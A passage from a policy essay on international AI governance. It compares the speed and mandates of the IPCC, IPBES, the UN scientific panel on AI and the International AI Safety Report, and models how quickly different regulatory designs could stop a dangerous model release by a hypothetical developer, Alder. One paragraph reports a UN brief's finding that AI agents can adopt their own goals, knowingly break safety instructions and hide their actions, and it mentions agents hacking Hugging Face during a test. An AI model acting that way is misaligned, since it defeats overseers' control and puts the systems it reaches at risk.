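| IPCC | Five to seven years | Authors and governments, line by line |
| IPBES | About three years | Authors and governments, in less detail |
| International AI Safety Report | About a year | The chair and the writers |
| UN panel on AI | A year, with briefs in between | The panel's members |

Government approval explains only part of the difference in the table. The approval sessions are short (the one in Berlin lasted six days), and governments and officials cause longer delays before any scientist starts writing. The IPCC took two years from the start of its current cycle to choose its authors. Governments agreed to create the UN panel in September 2024, spent 11 months settling its terms and then took more than five months to appoint its members. The members needed only four months to produce a report.

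The panel may not stay this fast. The IPCC finished its first report in 1990, less than two years after its first meeting, but slowed as its procedures grew more elaborate.

### What the UN panel may publish

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the resolution that created the panel, calls for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". In Alder's case, the panel could report that models of this kind break into most of a standard set of networks and that a particular safeguard halves their success rate, but it could not advise governments to make the safeguard compulsory. It also has no right to demand a model or a log, since its job is to synthesise existing research.

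The resolution limits the panel to non-military uses of AI. That is awkward for a subject like hacking, because an army and a criminal gang could use the same model to break into the same hospital.

The panel has already come close to exceeding its mandate. In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) calls a UN platform "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This is nearly a recommendation, and it favours the UN, which set up the panel.

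The September brief came close to judging a company. According to the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". The panel worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. These findings are useful, but they concern a named firm's system, so the panel had moved from synthesis towards investigation without an investigator's power to demand evidence.

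Governments disagreed about how much influence they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. They largely prevailed, and the panel publishes its findings without UN review or approval.

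The General Assembly still has some indirect influence over the panel. It appoints the members for three years at a time, and the panel's chairs must hear governments' views up to twice a year. The panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027, a few months after the next yearly report. Panel members who want it to continue might soften that report, and outsiders would find this harder to detect than cuts to an IPCC draft.

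The resolution also left out rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of all member governments decides how to handle conflicts of interest, prepare reports and reach decisions. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel, so they settled for a vague text, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote. The text requires members to disclose their interests but doesn't set out who decides whether a member with a conflict must stand aside, or how many members must support a finding. The preliminary report claims "a broad consensus" but adds that members don't necessarily endorse every point.

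This gap has already caused trouble. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It isn't obvious which way such ties would push the panel, because a donor who has funded an AI company and also worries about AI could prefer either a gentler or a more alarming report. Either way, a panel that assesses an incident at OpenAI needs a published rule for who may work on the assessment.

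The missing rules matter most for the briefs, which the Council on Foreign Relations says undergo less scientific scrutiny than the yearly reports. The September brief was published as an "advance unedited version". A company that disliked its conclusions could reasonably ask who had checked them.

### What governments have done with the findings

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, hoped the panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity (Euronews, 2026). Britain has AISI's test results, but most governments have nobody who can assess a frontier model, so they would gain the most from a shared report.

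The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Thousands of people took part and sent in more than 1,600 written contributions, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. UN News (2026) reported that Guterres told governments "do not wait".

The Dialogue had no power to make anyone act faster. Its chairs produce a summary, which binds nobody. The next yearly report from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The chairs of that meeting will consult governments on "common understandings", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy.

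The United States opposes even the UN's AI panel. It voted against the list of members in February, when the General Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two. According to the Inquirer, an American diplomat said the country would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The UN picked the 40 members, two of them American, from more than 2,600 candidates after three UN bodies reviewed them.

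The panel has no authority over AI companies, so the United States was not ceding any to it. The diplomat's objection makes more sense as a worry that other governments might later use the panel's findings to justify rules for American companies.

By early December 2026, no government appeared to have made a rule because of the panel's findings. Burnham's proposals of 30 November resemble some practices that the September brief reviewed, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny. But *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) attributes his warning to conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies, and doesn't mention the panel.

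The yearly International AI Safety Report has also given warnings that nobody was required to answer. At a discussion of the second edition in February 2026, Bengio said a key emerging risk was the rise of agents that can run for long periods with passwords and internet access, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Five months later, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. The warning was too general to identify that test in advance, but a regulator with a duty to respond to the report might have asked developers how they contained their agents.

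### Where the proposals put enforcement

Ho and colleagues would keep their scientific commission separate from the governance organisation, which would set standards and might monitor compliance. They expect limited research and political pressure to hamper the commission, and they doubt the governance organisation could easily update its standards fast enough. Because the commission would be intergovernmental, governments could delay it as they delay the IPCC.

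In 2023, Robert Trager of Oxford University and his colleagues proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify countries and leave national regulators to oversee companies. It would check whether each country's rules and regulator met an agreed standard, much as the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities. Governments would enforce the standard by refusing imports that contained AI from uncertified countries, and could also deny those countries AI chips.

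This keeps international diplomacy out of urgent cases. A certified British regulator could stop Alder's release without consulting anyone abroad. But a country whose regulator ignored a dangerous model would keep its certificate until somebody reviewed it. The Financial Action Task Force, another body Trager drew on, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. It normally gives a failing country a year to improve before considering it for the list.

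Belfield's international agency, with its double mandate, would grow out of the network of national AI safety institutes, starting with joint evaluations and moving on to inspections of data centres. But national regulators would still be the ones able to act quickly, through what he calls release gates. If independent tests didn't show that a model was acceptably safe, a regulator could demand more tests, safeguards or training before allowing its release. Governments that didn't run such a system would face a slower penalty, the loss of their country's supply of advanced chips. Belfield expects that building all this could take decades.

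Pouget and colleagues deal only with assessment and propose two separate reports. The UN would write a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved so that they would accept its conclusions. Independent scientists would write a narrower one every year on the risks of advanced AI. The two groups could share advisers and attend each other's meetings, but linking the reports' publication dates would let a dispute over one delay the other.

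The UN did something close to what the paper had advised against. Its panel covers everything from agriculture to child safety, as Pouget and colleagues recommended for the UN, but scientists run it without the government involvement that was meant to win acceptance. Pouget and colleagues had warned that such a panel might say too little about risk and still lack political support. The September brief suggests that the concern about risk was exaggerated, but the American vote gives some support to the concern about politics. Bengio leads the yearly safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, which should make the two easier to coordinate but also makes the opinions governments get from them less independent.

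The narrower report still needs a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues considered three. The network of safety institutes has the technical knowledge but few members. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has long experience of producing yearly reports but would find it hard to include China as an equal. The International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, has members worldwide but less secure funding. AISI has continued to support the report in the meantime.

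Any host would have trouble getting data from companies. Pouget and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that would collect companies' test results, remove confidential details and pass on the rest. They also note that safety institutes with regulatory powers may have a different relationship with industry from those without, which cautiously raises the problem of disclosure to an enforcer. The UN panel's report says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share, so voluntary arrangements haven't yet solved the problem of access.

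These proposals agree partly because they share authors. Trager also co-wrote the papers led by Ho and by Pouget, as well as *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), which seeks to balance rigour and legitimacy. Belfield co-wrote the Pouget paper too. Chinese institutions have led some of the work elsewhere. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mostly by Chinese researchers, calls for a system centred on the UN, and China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

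Britain's plan is the newest and least specific. Britain wants to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would have four guardrails: people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in; developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts could check how developers managed those risks; and AI would serve good purposes and stay out of the wrong hands. The Prime Minister's Office doesn't say who the experts would be, whether they could demand a model, or who would act if a developer failed the check.

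AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, so the British government is already giving its AI testers part of the job of setting standards. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to put international agreement ahead of a British law. This could be slow, because the G20 works by consensus. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) warns that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

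| Proposal | Who assesses | Who can compel a developer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission and governance organisation | An intergovernmental scientific commission | Probably national governments, with the governance organisation monitoring |
| International AI Organisation | National regulators, which the organisation audits | National regulators, under threat of trade restrictions on their country |
| International AI Agency | Safety institutes and the agency | National regulators, under threat of losing chips for their country |
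| Two separate reports | The UN and a group of independent scientists | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact | Independent experts and AISI, in a role still to be settled | Not yet decided |

### A dangerous result three weeks before release

Most of these proposals rely on a national regulator to stop a dangerous release, so the system's speed depends on how each country divides the work. Suppose Alder plans to release its next model on day 21. On day 0, testers find that the model, with its safeguards on, breaks into 62 of 100 test networks. The legal limit is 50. The table gives the assumed number of days for each step under three designs.

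| Step (all durations assumed) | Joined agency | Two unlinked bodies | Two linked bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers repeat the test and write it up | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| The finding reaches the enforcer | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| The enforcer decides whether to act | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| The enforcer repeats the tests | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Alder replies to the proposed order | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| The enforcer makes a final decision | 2 | 2 | 2 |
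| Order takes effect | Day 14 | Day 40 | Day 17 |

A joined agency can compel Alder to hand over the model and its logs from the start. Alder could challenge a demand for logs in court, but it can't appeal the test result, because the result alone doesn't stop the release. Once the agency issues its order on day 14, Alder can ask a judge to suspend it until the court has heard the full case. If we also assume the judge takes five days, Alder has an answer by day 19.

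Even in this design, some staff would probably have to work separately, because American law generally bars officials who investigate or prosecute a case from advising whoever decides it.

If the two bodies are unlinked, the assessor can't compel anyone, so Alder, which lent it the model, could withdraw it. The assessor gives Alder a week to check the report for trade secrets and publishes it on day 10. The enforcer first hears of the problem then, and it doesn't have to act. If it opens a case a week later, it can compel Alder to supply the model, but it has no right to the assessor's files and spends two weeks repeating the tests. The order arrives on day 40, after the model has been on sale for 19 days, and Alder can then appeal. If Alder has already released the weights publicly, the order can't get them back.

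In the linked design, the assessor can legally demand the model and must immediately send its full results to the enforcer. The enforcer has five days either to propose an order or to publish its reasons for doing nothing. It can rely on the assessor's tests in court. The order takes effect on day 17, and Alder can appeal as before. The order stays in force until the judge rules on day 22, a day after the planned release.

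The assessor can't overrule an enforcer that declines to act, but a court could review the enforcer's published reasons if the law let a hospital or another likely victim bring a case.

### Delay from division, law and politics

Alder's reply and the final decision take nine days in every design. A fair legal process requires this time, so joining the two bodies wouldn't remove it. Separating the bodies adds 26 days when they have no link, but only three when they have a good one.

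Repeating the tests accounts for 14 of the 26 days, so the rule on evidence matters more than how the bodies are organised. If courts insisted that the enforcer run its own tests, the linked bodies would need until day 31. To avoid this, the assessor would have to test to a legal standard from the start and record who handled the model and how they set it up. This would be tedious for testers and might add a day or two to the first step.

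The joined agency could easily lose its three-day lead. If Alder's engineers were more guarded with testers who could fine the company, and this delayed the dangerous result by four days, the joined agency would finish after the linked bodies. The engineers might show some of the same caution towards a linked assessor.

Changing other rules can make a larger difference. Each row of the next table changes one assumption, and any date after day 21 means that Alder has already released the model.

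| Rule | Joined agency | Two unlinked bodies | Two linked bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Day 14 | Day 40 | Day 17 |
| The linked enforcer has two weeks to respond | Day 14 | Day 40 | Day 26 |
| Ministers take ten days to approve the order | Day 24 | Day 50 | Day 27 |
| The enforcer can pause a release before hearing from Alder | Day 5 | Day 17 | Day 8 |

If a linked enforcer used all of a two-week deadline, like the AI Office's for alerts, its order would come five days after Alder's release. With the 90 days that American transport officials have to answer a safety recommendation, the order would come on day 102.

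If ministers had to approve the order, even the joined agency would act too late. Alder could also lobby the ministers during those ten days, and they might have good reasons to listen if hospitals were waiting for the model. This delay would come from political approval, so critics of a divided system shouldn't blame it on the division.

All three designs would act in time if the enforcer could pause the release first and hear Alder's case afterwards, though in the unlinked design the enforcer would also need to be able to act on the published report. But a false alarm would cost Alder sales before it could reply. The law could limit the damage by ending the pause after, say, 30 days unless the enforcer confirmed it. The law should also leave the decision to pause with the enforcer, so that testers have no reason to raise their threshold for reporting.

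If the rules let an appeal automatically suspend an order, Alder could appeal against the joined agency's order on day 14 and still release the model on day 21 as planned.

International approval would take longer than any of these steps. Suppose an order needed approval from a board of governments that met every three months. The average wait for a meeting would be about six weeks, so an order ready on day 14 would take effect around day 60 if the board approved it at the first meeting. The UN panel, working as fast as it did in September, would publish its account of the danger at about the same time.

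For urgent cases, this favours Trager's approach, in which national regulators stop releases and an international body checks the regulators. But a British order would bind Alder only in Britain, and criminals could still use a version sold elsewhere to attack British hospitals. Certified countries could agree in advance to honour one another's pauses for a few weeks, so that their scientists could examine the evidence before anyone had the model.
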